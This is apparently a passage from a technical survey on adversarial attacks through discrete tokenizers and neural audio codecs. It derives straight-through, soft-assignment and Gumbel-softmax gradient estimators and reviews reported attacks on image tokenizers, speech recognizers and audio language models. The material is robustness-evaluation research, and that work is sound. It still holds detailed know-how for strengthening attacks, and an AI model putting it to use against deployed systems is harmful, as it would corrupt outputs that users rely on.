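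Athalye and colleagues tested several defences, including a related scheme called thermometer encoding. It turns each pixel into a row of binary numbers, with a 1 for every threshold the pixel exceeds. One number becomes many, so a plain identity does not fit here either, and they used a ramp for each threshold, flat below it and rising with slope 1 above it. The defence's developers had built an attack for discrete inputs, which left the classifier with 50% accuracy at a perturbation of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. BPDA with the ramp reduced accuracy to 1% at less than half that perturbation, and to 0% at the full 0.031.

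### End-to-end attacks on image tokenizers

The clearest results for the estimator against learned codebooks come from images. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked complete systems that read images through a tokenizer with a learned codebook, using a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the quantization step. One system, FuseLIP, represents images and text in a common space and correctly classified 93.6% of images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, when not under attack. Its accuracy fell to 2.6% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range, and to 0.0% at 4/255. Accuracy with UniTok, a tokenizer with several codebooks, fell from 99.2% to 0.0% at 2/255.

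These classification results do not isolate the estimator's contribution, because they come from AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes one gradient-free method. The retrieval experiments isolate it by using only 100 iterations of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. With the straight-through gradient alone, the attack at 4/255 cut FuseLIP's accuracy from 71.8% to 0.8% on one retrieval task and from 69.2% to 1.4% on the other.

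Bhagwatkar and colleagues also compared losses that measure how far the attack moves the tokenizer's output, either before or after quantization. They note that the estimator gives the same gradient information in both cases and only the value of the loss differs. This is exactly true of the quantizer's derivative, which is $I$ in both cases. But the gradient of the distance depends on whether the distance is measured at $h$ or at $q$, so the two updates differ slightly when the quantization error is large.

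Prescott and colleagues' attack on speech codecs was much weaker than Bhagwatkar and colleagues' attack on images, but the two studies differ in more than the type of data. Bhagwatkar and colleagues substituted the identity only for the derivative of the quantization step and kept the encoder's true derivative, while Prescott and colleagues replaced the derivative of the entire codec. The speech systems also rebuilt a waveform before recognition. The image results show that a codebook does not in itself make straight-through gradients ineffective, so replacing the entire codec's derivative is a likely reason the speech attack was weak.

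## Soft assignment: letting nearby codewords share the weight

Soft assignment accounts for the positions of the other codewords, which the straight-through estimator ignores. The attacker's copy of the tokenizer computes a weighted average of all the codewords instead of picking one, with larger weights for nearer codewords. This average changes smoothly as the embedding moves, so backpropagation can use its ordinary derivative.

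The usual weights are a softmax of the negative squared distances. For an embedding $h$ and codewords $c_1, \dots, c_K$,

$$s_j(h) = \frac{e^{-\lVert h - c_j \rVert^2/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert h - c_i \rVert^2/\tau}}, \qquad \tilde q(h) = \sum_j s_j(h)\, c_j .$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the nearest codeword gets all the weight and $\tilde q$ becomes the hard output $Q(h)$. At very high temperatures, all the weights are nearly equal and $\tilde q$ is close to the average of the whole codebook, wherever $h$ lies.

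The ratio between two weights depends on how far $h$ is from the wall between their cells. If $c_k$ is the nearest codeword, $c_j$ is another codeword at distance $D$ from it, and $m$ is the distance from $h$ to the wall they share, then

$$\frac{s_j}{s_k} = e^{-2Dm/\tau}.$$

A neighbouring codeword therefore gets noticeable weight only if $h$ lies within a few multiples of $\tau/(2D)$ of its wall. The temperature $\tau$ is in units of squared distance, so a value of 1 may be high for one codebook and low for another.

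### Origin in learned compression

The relaxation comes from work on compression. *Soft-to-Hard Vector Quantization for End-to-End Learning Compressible Representations* (Agustsson, Mentzer and colleagues, 2017) trains networks that replace their internal values with entries from a short list of centres. It starts with soft weights and gradually hardens them by increasing a hardness parameter equal to $1/\tau$. The paper cites earlier related methods, including work from 1992 that applied gradual hardening to clustering and vector quantization.

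Their two experiments used different schedules. For image compression, they quantized blocks of four values with 1,000 centres and adjusted the hardness so that the gap between the hard and soft quantization errors would halve over the first 50,000 of 800,000 iterations and keep shrinking towards zero. For compressing an image classifier with 464,154 weights, they started the hardness at 0.4 and multiplied it by 1.001 at every step. They switched to hard assignment after it had grown about twentyfold, equivalent to lowering the temperature from 2.5 to about 0.125. The compressed classifier was about 20 times smaller and had an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 92.6% for the original.

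They switched because values almost equally close to two centres can get very large gradients as the assignment hardens. They also warn that if hardening is too fast, the gradients vanish before the network has learned anything, and if it is too slow, the network may learn to undo the softness by growing large weights.

The first danger applies fully to an attacker. The second takes a different form because the tokenizer's weights are frozen and only the recording changes. The attack can still settle on a perturbation that produces blended codewords, which the real tokenizer never outputs. It then succeeds less often when the attacker switches back to hard assignment, a loss called the relaxation gap.

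### The derivative of a blended codeword

Differentiating the softmax gives the change in each weight as the embedding moves:

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial h} = \frac{2}{\tau}\, s_j\,(c_j - \tilde q).$$

Moving $h$ towards $c_j$, as seen from the current average, increases the weight of $c_j$. Multiplying by the codewords and adding up gives the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the blended codeword:

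$$J = \frac{\partial \tilde q}{\partial h} = \frac{2}{\tau} \sum_j s_j\,(c_j - \tilde q)(c_j - \tilde q)^{\top}.$$

The sum is the covariance matrix of the codewords under the weights $s_j$, so the Jacobian $J$ is that matrix times $2/\tau$. It is large in directions where the codewords that share the weight differ and zero where they agree. If only two codewords have appreciable weight, $J$ is nonzero only along the line between them. The attacker then gets a gradient along the line to the neighbouring token, which straight-through copying cannot provide.

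The Jacobian vanishes at both extremes of temperature. For an input inside a cell, as $\tau$ approaches zero, the weights of all codewords except the nearest shrink exponentially, so the covariance shrinks faster than the factor $2/\tau$ grows. As $\tau$ goes to infinity, the weights approach $1/K$ and the covariance approaches that of the whole codebook, so the Jacobian goes to zero with $2/\tau$.

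The two failures are different for PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient and so takes full-sized steps even when the gradient is small everywhere. At high temperatures, PGD fails because every frame has nearly the same blended codeword, so the later layers receive almost nothing of the original recording. When the temperature is low enough, the weights of the other codewords round to exactly zero. The gradient is then zero too, and the perturbation stops changing, as it does without a surrogate.

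By contrast, when an embedding lies on a wall between two codewords a distance $D$ apart, each has half the weight, and the Jacobian along the line between them is $D^2/(2\tau)$, which grows without limit as the temperature falls. This growth causes the large gradients that Agustsson and colleagues avoided by switching to hard assignment. In an attack, one waveform sample usually affects several frames. At low temperatures, the frames near a wall, whose tokens are also the easiest to flip, determine the direction in which PGD moves that sample.

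Straight-through copying is a limiting case of soft assignment. If the codewords fill the space around $h$ densely and evenly, the weights form a bell curve centred on $h$, with variance $\tau/2$ in each direction. The blended codeword is then $h$, and the Jacobian is $(2/\tau)(\tau/2)I = I$. This holds approximately in a real codebook only if the weights extend well beyond the spacing between codewords but not to the edge of the codebook. Soft assignment should therefore add little when codewords are dense and matter most when the codebook is coarse.

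### Temperature in the toy case

In the toy case, the embedding $h = 0.3$ lies at squared distances of 0.09 and 0.49 from codewords 0 and 1, so token 1 has weight $s = 1/(1 + e^{0.4/\tau})$. The blended codeword also equals $s$, and its derivative with respect to $h$ is $(2/\tau)\,s(1-s)$. The surrogate gradient is this derivative times the slope of the loss, $2 - 5.6s$, and it must be negative for descent to raise $h$ towards token 1.

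| Temperature | Weight of token 1 | Slope of the loss at the blend | Derivative of the blend | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.490 | −0.74 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.401 | −0.25 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | +1.90 | 0.35 | +0.67 |
| 0.01 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | +2.00 | $8 \times 10^{-16}$ | $+2 \times 10^{-15}$ |

At temperature 1, the gradient has the correct sign. Steps of 0.1 move $h$ from 0.3 to 0.6, past the boundary at 0.5, so the hard tokenizer outputs token 1. At temperature 0.1, the gradient has the wrong sign and is about five times as large. The sign changes at a temperature of about 0.68, where the blend passes the peak of the loss curve near 0.36.

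A higher temperature helps because it moves the point where the attacker measures the slope. The blend of 0.018 is still on token 0's side of the peak, but the blend of 0.401 is past the peak, where the loss is already falling towards token 1. This move explains the change of sign, since the derivative of the blend is positive at every temperature.

The toy case also shows why attackers start at a high temperature and then lower it. An attack that starts at temperature 0.1 moves away from token 1 and never returns. If the attack instead starts at temperature 1 and drops to 0.1 after the embedding reaches 0.6, the gradient at that point is about −6.2, which pushes the embedding further into the new cell.

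Here the attack succeeds only if it uses the blend in both the forward and backward passes. If it uses the real codeword forward and the soft derivative backward, as in BPDA, the slope comes from token 0 and is $+2$. Multiplying that slope by a positive derivative gives the wrong sign at every temperature. For some image defences, however, Athalye and colleagues found that using an approximation in both passes was much less effective than BPDA, so neither choice is better in general.

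With a soft forward pass, the loss that the attacker monitors is no longer the loss of the deployed system. At temperature 1, the relaxed loss falls only from 1.35 to 1.25 by the time the embedding reaches 0.6, while the real loss falls from 1 to 0.2. The relaxed loss understates the attack's success in this example, but with a different loss function it could just as well overstate it. The attacker has to run the hard tokenizer to find out how well the attack worked.

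### Soft tokens for a language model

On the index path, soft assignment blends rows of the language model's embedding table. The model receives $\sum_j s_j E_j$ in place of a single row. If $g$ is the gradient at this input and $u_j = E_j \cdot g$ is the score of token $j$, the gradient at the pre-quantization embedding is

$$\nabla_h L = \frac{2}{\tau} \sum_j s_j\,(u_j - \bar u)(c_j - \tilde q), \qquad \bar u = \sum_j s_j u_j .$$

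This is a covariance between scores and codewords. Descent moves $h$ towards nearby codewords whose scores are below the weighted average, and away from those with higher scores.

Blending table rows is more questionable than blending codewords. A mixture of two neighbouring codewords gives the decoder a vector close to both, but the table rows of the same two tokens may be far apart. Their mixture can therefore be unlike anything the language model processed in training, and the scores computed there may be uninformative. The one-hot straight-through step avoids this problem, but it measures every score at the current token. The same formula then applies, with $g$ taken at the real row.

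### Relaxing a residual chain

In an RVQ tokenizer, the attacker relaxes every codebook and subtracts the blended codeword at each stage:

$$r_1 = h, \qquad \tilde q_k = \sum_j s_j^{(k)}(r_k)\, c_j^{(k)}, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - \tilde q_k .$$

If $J_k$ is the Jacobian of stage $k$, each residual has the derivative $I - J_k$ with respect to the one before. The sum of the blended codewords equals $h$ minus the last residual, because every stage subtracts exactly what it adds to the sum. The total derivative is therefore

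$$\frac{\partial \hat z}{\partial h} = I - (I - J_N)(I - J_{N-1}) \cdots (I - J_1).$$

If all the $J_k$ are zero, the total is zero, as with the hard codec. If any $J_k$ is the identity, so is the total, which is the straight-through result for a chain with gradients flowing through the subtraction.

The total derivative tends towards the identity as the chain gets longer, even when each stage transmits little. If every $J_k$ is $0.2I$, the total derivative is $0.36I$ with two codebooks, $0.83I$ with eight and $0.999I$ with 32. At a suitable temperature, a soft gradient through a deep chain may therefore differ little from a straight-through gradient.

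This holds only while the individual Jacobians are moderate. Near a wall, $J_k$ can be as large as $D^2/(2\tau)$ in one direction. If it exceeds 1, the factor $I - J_k$ reverses the component in that direction for later stages. If it exceeds 2, the factor also amplifies that component, which happens with equal weights on two codewords when $D^2 > 4\tau$. A few such stages in a row could produce a very large gradient that is largely unrelated to the hard codec, especially late in a cooling schedule.

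Another problem with the forward pass is that later stages receive residuals the hard codec would never produce. At high temperature, the first blended codeword is close to the codebook's average, so subtracting it removes little of what is specific to the frame. The second codebook, trained on small residuals, then receives most of the original embedding.

Adding a second stage to the toy case, with codewords $-0.25$ and $+0.25$, shows the effect. The hard codec subtracts token 0 from 0.3, which leaves a residual of 0.3, and then picks $+0.25$. At temperature 1 the blended first codeword is 0.401, so the residual is $-0.101$ and the nearest second codeword is $-0.25$. The relaxed chain therefore gives more weight to the wrong second token before the attacker has changed anything. At temperature 0.1 the residual is 0.282 and the nearest second codeword is $+0.25$, as in the hard codec, but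 the gradient at the first stage has the wrong sign.

On the index path, the weights of token $k$ depend on $r_k$, whose derivative with respect to $h$ is $(I - J_{k-1}) \cdots (I - J_1)$. At low temperature this product is close to the identity, so gradients can reach $h$ from every level, as in the straight-through version that detaches the subtracted codeword. If the first Jacobian were exactly the identity, the product would be zero and only the first token would contribute. Soft assignment lies between these two cases, and the temperature determines which one it is closer to.

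Mimi needs a different formula, because the product covers only its residual chain, which has up to 31 levels according to *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026). The plain codebook, level 0, adds a separate term:

$$\frac{\partial \hat z}{\partial h} = J_0 + I - (I - J_{31}) \cdots (I - J_1).$$

This leaves out a change of dimension. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* reports that Mimi's codewords have 256 dimensions, half as many as its embeddings. Projections into and out of the smaller space therefore multiply both parts.

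DAC requires more care, because it uses one set of vectors for the lookup and another for the output. Kumar and colleagues compare unit-length versions of the projected embedding and the codewords, but they pass the chosen codeword on at its original length. The soft weights depend on the unit-length codewords $\hat e_j$, while the blend consists of the original codewords $e_j$. Write $p$ for the projected embedding, $u = p/\lVert p \rVert$ for its direction, and $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ for the matrices that project into and out of the small space. One stage then has the derivative

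$$J_k = W_{\text{out}} \left[\frac{2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}_s(e, \hat e)\right] \frac{I - uu^{\top}}{\lVert p \rVert}\, W_{\text{in}} .$$

If the attacker backpropagates through the normalization, the factor $I - uu^{\top}$ removes changes in the vector's length. Straight-through copying can waste part of a step on these changes.

Finite scalar quantization is the simplest case. Squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so the softmax over the whole codebook splits into a separate softmax for each coordinate. With eight coordinates and three levels each, 24 weights give exactly the same result as 6,561 codeword weights. The Jacobian is diagonal, and each entry is $2/\tau$ times the variance of the level in that coordinate. Neighbouring levels are always one unit apart, so a given temperature has the same effect in every coordinate and in every tokenizer that rounds to whole numbers.

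### SoftVQ-PGD against three codecs

Prescott and colleagues tested a relaxed RVQ attack on the vector path, with a codec in front of a speech recognizer. They used EnCodec, DAC and Mimi at depths from 2 to 32 codebooks, and two recognizers, Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0. The recordings were read audiobooks from the clean test set of LibriSpeech. Their attack, SoftVQ-PGD, optimizes through soft codebooks for 100 steps while the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1. They made the final measurement with the real, hard codec.

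They compared it with two other attacks. The first was ordinary PGD against the recognizer alone, with the codec added only afterwards. The word error rate followed a U shape as the number of codebooks grew, because the codec itself damaged the speech when it had very few codebooks and reproduced the perturbation when it had many. This would suggest that an evaluator could choose the number of codebooks that defends best. At a perturbation bound of 0.001, the neural codecs also led to fewer errors than Opus, a conventional codec, at a similar bitrate, and fewer than MP3 at 8 kbps.

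The second attack is BPDA, with the identity as the backward pass for the whole codec. It gave the following word error rates, in percent, for three perturbation bounds $\varepsilon$. The neural codecs and Opus ran at about 4.5 kbps, and MP3 at 8 kbps.

| Codec | Whisper, 0.005 | Whisper, 0.01 | Whisper, 0.02 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.01 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
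| MP3 | 59.15 | 104.69 | 107.46 | 21.50 | 24.15 | 30.14 |
| Opus | 21.87 | 32.57 | 55.08 | 21.85 | 29.94 | 46.97 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 7.10 | 11.15 | 24.66 | 6.93 | 10.01 | 18.84 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 7.03 | 8.70 | 16.09 | 5.66 | 7.76 | 14.23 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 7.04 | 10.77 | 23.15 | 5.22 | 7.81 | 13.52 |

Rates above 100% are possible because a recognizer can add words that nobody spoke. The codebook counts differ because Mimi produces far fewer frames per second. It needs all 32 codebooks that the released model supports (*Llama-Mimi*, 2025) to reach 4,400 bits per second.

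The attack was weak, so these numbers may make the neural codecs look like better defences than they are. At a bound of 0.02, BPDA raised Whisper's error rate to only 24.66% with EnCodec, compared with 95.52% for PGD without a codec. At 0.005, the three neural codecs are indistinguishable for Whisper, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1 percentage point. At 0.02, DAC gives clearly fewer errors than EnCodec, but that difference may reflect how poorly the identity function approximates DAC.

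Prescott and colleagues questioned the result, so they measured how far each attack moved the loss it was optimizing, averaged over codecs and depths. BPDA moved it only modestly, even with large perturbation bounds, while SoftVQ-PGD moved it substantially more against both recognizers. They concluded that BPDA had made the system look even more robust than PGD had because BPDA optimized poorly. An attacker who knows about the codec can always ignore it, so a well-optimized attack on the full system should do at least as much damage as one on the recognizer alone.

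At a bound of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD caused substantially more transcription errors than either of the other two attacks at shallow and intermediate depths. It generally caused the highest error rate of the three across codecs and recognizers.

The apparent best depth also largely disappeared under SoftVQ-PGD. Across perturbation bounds, the error rate often fell or levelled off as codebooks were added, with exceptions such as DAC with Whisper. Prescott and colleagues infer that the dip at intermediate depth comes from the attack rather than from RVQ itself. This is well supported, since a stronger attack removed most of the advantage without any change to the codec.

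The new trend may not be a property of RVQ either. The error rate could fall because deeper codecs preserve speech better, which makes recognition easier. It could also fall because the relaxation becomes less accurate as the chain gets longer, since each stage passes on a residual that the hard codec would not produce. In that case, a better surrogate would raise the error rate at large depths again.

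### The missing comparison with a straight-through quantizer

SoftVQ-PGD differs from the BPDA baseline in two ways. It replaces the identity with soft assignment at the quantizer, and it uses the true derivatives of the codec's encoder and decoder, which the baseline discards. Prescott and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that their relaxed attack is stronger than an identity around the whole codec, but it cannot show that soft assignment is better than a straight-through estimator around the quantizer alone.

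Bhagwatkar and colleagues' straight-through attack on image tokenizers succeeded, which suggests that much of the gain comes from restoring the derivatives. The formula for the total derivative also suggests that soft and straight-through gradients can be nearly the same in deep residual chains. Soft assignment has more room to help with two codebooks than with 32, and SoftVQ-PGD had its clearest advantage at shallow and intermediate depths. But treating the whole codec as the identity in the backward pass is also least accurate at shallow depths, where the rebuilt audio differs most from the input, so either effect could explain the pattern.

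A third attack would separate them by keeping the same encoder and decoder derivatives, loss, step size and number of iterations, but placing a straight-through identity around the codebooks. If it performed as well as SoftVQ-PGD, the weighting of nearby codewords would have contributed little.

The attacks were also untargeted, so any transcription error counted as progress. Many different changes to a recording can raise the error rate, so a surrogate that is right only on average may be good enough. A targeted attack needs particular outputs, and gradient errors on a few important frames could make it fail. The results do not extend directly to language models that read token indices, because both recognizers received rebuilt audio.

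Prescott and colleagues used a single, untuned temperature schedule throughout. Their error rates are therefore lower bounds on what a relaxed attack can achieve, and the bounds may be much looser for some codecs than for others.

### One temperature schedule, three latent scales

Multiplying an encoder's outputs and codewords by ten leaves the tokens unchanged but makes every squared distance 100 times larger, so the attacker needs a temperature 100 times higher to get the same weights. Codecs differ greatly in scale. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) gives standard deviations of about 50 for EnCodec's embeddings, 0.5 for DAC's and 0.05 for Mimi's.

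These figures do not translate directly into temperatures, because the three codecs measure distance in different spaces. The following comparison is an inference from their designs and assumes that the attack computes its soft weights in the space where each codec does its lookup.

EnCodec compares its 128-dimensional embeddings with the codewords directly, so the scale of the embeddings directly affects the weights. A standard deviation of 50 in every coordinate would give embeddings a typical length of around 560. If two neighbouring codewords were 400 apart, then at temperature 1, an embedding 0.125 from the boundary between them would already have a weight ratio of $e^{-100}$, near the limit of what single-precision arithmetic can represent. Each codeword would be 200 from that boundary, so almost every embedding would have a gradient of zero at the first codebook for the whole schedule.

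SoftVQ-PGD generally outperformed the other attacks across all three codec families, so such complete saturation is unlikely. The implementation may rescale distances, or EnCodec's embeddings may be smaller than the reported figure. Roh and colleagues' other numbers give some reason to doubt that figure. They say they scaled their perturbation budgets to each codec's standard deviation, starting from 1.0 for EnCodec. That would give 0.01 for DAC and 0.001 for Mimi, but they list 0.6194 and 0.2. On EnCodec, a budget of 1.0 also produced a perturbation with slightly more energy than the audio itself, which would be surprising if 1.0 were only 2% of a typical coordinate.

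The overall scale does not matter for DAC, because its lookup compares vectors of length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is at most 4, so at temperature 1 each of the 1,023 other codewords has at least $e^{-4}$ times the weight of the nearest one, and the nearest can never have more than about 5% of the total. The attack therefore begins by averaging over a large part of the codebook. At temperature 0.1, an embedding that coincides with its codeword would give that codeword roughly 70% of the weight, if the codewords cover an eight-dimensional sphere evenly. The relaxed DAC would thus resemble the real one only towards the end of the schedule.

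The effect of temperature 1 is harder to predict for Mimi, because Roh and colleagues measured the standard deviation of 0.05 before the projection to 256 dimensions, and Mimi computes its distances after it. If the projection preserved lengths, the squared distance between two unrelated embeddings would be about 2.6, and temperature 1 would spread the weight over many codewords. But the projection is a learned matrix that may enlarge or shrink the vectors, so determining the effect requires a measurement after the projection.

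Scale also changes along a residual chain. If each of EnCodec's codebooks halved the squared length of the residual, squared distances at the eighth codebook would be 128 times smaller than at the first. A single temperature would then give sharp assignments for the early tokens and blurred ones for the late tokens, and lowering it tenfold over the course of the attack would cover only part of that range. DAC avoids this problem by normalizing the vectors at every stage.

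An evaluator can correct for scale by running ordinary speech through the tokenizer and measuring, at each level, the typical difference $\Delta$ between the squared distances to the nearest and second-nearest codewords. Setting $\tau = \Delta / \ln \rho$ then gives the second codeword $1/\rho$ of the nearest one's weight in a typical frame, whatever the codec. The ratio $\rho$ still needs tuning. In the toy case, where $\Delta$ is 0.4, a ratio of 10 gives a temperature of 0.17, and the gradient has the wrong sign. The attack succeeds there only with ratios below 1.8, so it makes sense to try several starting values before attributing a failed attack to the tokenizer.

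## Gumbel-softmax: sampling tokens during the attack

A soft assignment feeds the later stages a blend of codewords that the deployed tokenizer never outputs. An attacker can avoid the blend by drawing one codeword at random in each forward pass, with nearer codewords more likely to be drawn. The language model then receives a real token that can vary between passes, so over many steps the attack measures the slope of the loss at several tokens and not just at the nearest. Gumbel-softmax lets the attacker backpropagate through this random draw.

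### The Gumbel-max trick and its relaxation

Suppose each codeword has a score $\theta_j$, called a logit, and the attacker wants to draw token $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_j}$. The Gumbel-max trick does this by adding noise to the logits and taking the largest. For each codeword, it draws a number $U_j$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes $\gamma_j = -\log(-\log U_j)$, which follows a Gumbel distribution. Then

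$$k = \arg\max_j\,(\theta_j + \gamma_j), \qquad P(k = j) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\theta_i}} .$$

The noise does not depend on the embedding. Once it is fixed, the token is an ordinary function of the logits, and only the argmax blocks the gradient. Two groups independently replaced the argmax with a softmax: Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. Their relaxed sample is

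$$y_j = \frac{e^{(\theta_j + \gamma_j)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{(\theta_i + \gamma_i)/\tau}} .$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, $y$ becomes a one-hot vector with the right probabilities. At high temperatures, all its entries are nearly equal.

The temperature divides both the logits and the noise, so it changes how sharp $y$ is but not which entry is largest. How random the token is depends on the size of the logits relative to the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 1.28 for any codebook. A natural choice of logits for a tokenizer is $\theta_j = -\beta \lVert h - c_j \rVert^2$, where the attacker sets the scale $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the sampled token agree more often with the deployed tokenizer, which always picks the nearest codeword.

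The relaxed version of the method passes $y$ itself to the later stages. The straight-through version passes on the one-hot vector $D$ of the drawn token and uses the derivative of $y$ in the backward pass:

$$\tilde y = y + \mathrm{sg}[D - y].$$

Jang and colleagues proposed the straight-through version for problems that require discrete values, such as quantized compression. In their tests on handwritten digits, the relaxed version did better. An autoencoder with 20 latent variables of ten classes each had a test loss of 101.5 with the relaxed version, 107.8 with the straight-through version and 110.9 with the ordinary straight-through estimator. The networks in those tests learned from relaxed samples, but a language model under attack is frozen and has only ever received single tokens, so the ranking may be different for it.

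A large codebook also makes it harder to keep relaxed samples away from the blends. Maddison and colleagues prove that if $\tau \le 1/(K-1)$, the density of $y$ is log-convex and so has no peak among the blends. With 1,024 codewords, this condition requires a temperature below 0.001.

### From the drawn token to the waveform

On the index path, the attacker multiplies $\tilde y$ by the language model's embedding table and feeds in $\sum_j \tilde y_j E_j$. In the forward pass, this is exactly the row of the drawn token. In the backward pass, the gradient $g$ at that row gives every token a score $u_j = E_j \cdot g$, and with $\beta = 1$ the gradient at the pre-quantization embedding is

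$$\nabla_h L = \frac{2}{\tau} \sum_j y_j\,(u_j - \bar u)(c_j - \bar c), \qquad \bar u = \sum_j y_j u_j, \quad \bar c = \sum_j y_j c_j .$$

This has the same form as the gradient of a soft assignment, except that the weights $y_j$ contain noise and the scores come from the row of the drawn token, which may not be the nearest one.

Attacks on text models already used the multiplication by an embedding table. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives each position in a text its own set of logits, draws relaxed tokens with Gumbel noise and adjusts the logits by gradient descent. Those logits are free parameters, so the attacker can move probability to any word. A speech attacker has less freedom because the logits are distances from one embedding, $h$, which the attacker can change only through the waveform. Moving $h$ towards one codeword also changes its distance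 to all the others.

Gumbel noise is not always useful. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of text models, uses the same relaxation without the noise because its method requires derivatives, not sampled candidates. It finds that the derivative of the softmax is nearly zero when the weights are close to one-hot. Gumbel noise solves that problem for a tokenizer only if it is large enough to raise a second codeword's score to about that of the nearest one.

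Finite scalar quantization needs far fewer random numbers because each coordinate can be sampled separately, just as the soft weights split by coordinate. With eight coordinates of three levels each, a frame needs 24 Gumbel variables instead of 6,561.

### Two possible draws in the toy case

In the toy case, the embedding is $h = 0.3$, the codewords are 0 and 1, and the loss is $1 + 2q - 2.8q^2$. With $\beta = 1$, the logits are $-0.09$ and $-0.49$, so Gumbel-softmax samples token 1 with probability $1/(1 + e^{0.4}) = 0.40$ and token 0 with probability 0.60.

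The derivative of token 1's weight with respect to $h$ is $(2/\tau)\,y_1(1-y_1)$. This is positive for every draw, so the gradient has the same sign as the loss's slope at the drawn token. If token 0 is drawn, the slope is $+2$ and descent lowers $h$, away from token 1. If token 1 is drawn, the slope is $-3.6$ and descent raises $h$, which is the right direction.

At a very low temperature, the derivative is close to zero unless the two noisy logits nearly tie. Near a tie, the two tokens are equally likely to win, so the two slopes get equal weight and average $(2 - 3.6)/2 = -0.8$. The average derivative of the weight is $2 \cdot 0.40 \cdot 0.60 = 0.48$, so the average gradient is $-0.8 \cdot 0.48 = -0.38$.

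This equals the gradient of the expected loss. If $p(h)$ is the probability of token 1, the expected loss is $1 - 0.8\,p(h)$, and the derivative of $p$ at 0.3 is also 0.48. The two gradients agree because the average of the slopes at the two tokens, $-0.8$, equals the difference between their losses. Averaging the slopes at both ends is the trapezoid rule for integrating the slope from 0 to 1, which is exact for a quadratic loss because its slope is linear. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* derives the same limit for neurons that output 0 or 1, using uniform noise. A language model's loss is not generally quadratic in the choice of token, so some bias usually remains at any temperature.

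### Bias and variance

Raising the temperature changes both the average gradient and its spread:

| Temperature | Share of weight on token 1's slope | Average gradient | Standard deviation of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.38 | 11.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | −0.35 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.43 | −0.13 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | −0.012 | 0.14 |

At temperature 10, every draw has nearly the same derivative, so the average gradient weights each token's slope by how often that token is drawn. The average still has the correct sign at $h = 0.3$. For embeddings below about 0.2, however, token 1 is drawn too rarely to outweigh token 0, and the average has the wrong sign. At very low temperatures, the average has the correct sign for every embedding.

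A low temperature increases the variance of the gradient. At temperature 0.01, the derivative can reach 50, but only about one draw in 100 is close enough to a tie to produce a large value. Jang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for training. They start at a high temperature and lower it to a small but nonzero value. In one experiment they never went below 0.5, and in another a fixed temperature of 1 was sufficient.

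The variance matters more if the attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does. The average in the toy case is negative because the slope at token 1 is steeper, not because token 1 comes up more often. If the attacker takes the sign after each single draw, 60% of the steps go the wrong way, and the embedding drifts away from token 1. Averaging four draws before taking the sign raises the share of correct steps at temperature 10 from 40% to about 53%. A real waveform sample usually affects several frames, each with its own noise, so its gradient already averages out some of the noise, though those frames may need different changes.

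Part of the variance is avoidable. It arises because many noise values lead to the same token but give different derivatives. In *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020) first draw the token, then average the derivative over several noise values that would have produced it. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cannot increase the variance. In the toy case at temperature 0.1, averaging over all such noise values cuts the standard deviation from 3.6 to 1.4.

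This estimator evaluates the loss only once, so it adds relatively little running time when the model behind the tokenizer does most of the computing. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) reports that it was around three times slower than the alternatives when training small autoencoders. The slowdown should be much smaller with a language model that has billions of parameters.

ReinMax, introduced in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023), is designed to estimate the average of the two slopes directly. In the toy case, it multiplies the slope by 0.60 when the draw gives token 1 and by 0.40 when it gives token 0. The resulting estimates, $-2.16$ and $+0.80$, average exactly $-0.38$ and have a standard deviation of 1.45. Gumbel-softmax gets as close to that average only at temperatures where its standard deviation is about eight times as large.

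ReinMax is still noisier than the ordinary straight-through estimator with random tokens. In one of Wang and Bui's autoencoders, the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They propose two versions of ReinMax with less variance, and both outperformed the original in training. But their latent variables had few classes, so it is unclear how well the ranking holds for a codebook with thousands of entries.

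### What the noise adds to a soft assignment

When the forward pass uses the real codeword and the backward pass uses deterministic soft weights, the toy gradient at temperature 1 is $+0.96$, which has the wrong sign. Drawing the tokens at random changes the average gradient to $-0.13$, which has the correct sign. Using a deterministic blend in both passes also gives the correct sign at that temperature, but it measures the slope at a point between the codewords, while sampling uses slopes only at tokens the language model can receive.

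This benefit comes from the noise in the forward pass. An attacker could draw the token at random and still use noise-free weights in the backward pass, which Paulus and colleagues treat as a separate estimator. A version of this estimator tied with straight-through Gumbel-softmax at 107.8 in Jang and colleagues' autoencoder test and did slightly worse on another task. But if the two passes don't share noise, lowering the temperature cannot give the two slopes equal weight. Each slope is still weighted by its token's probability, so the bias remains.

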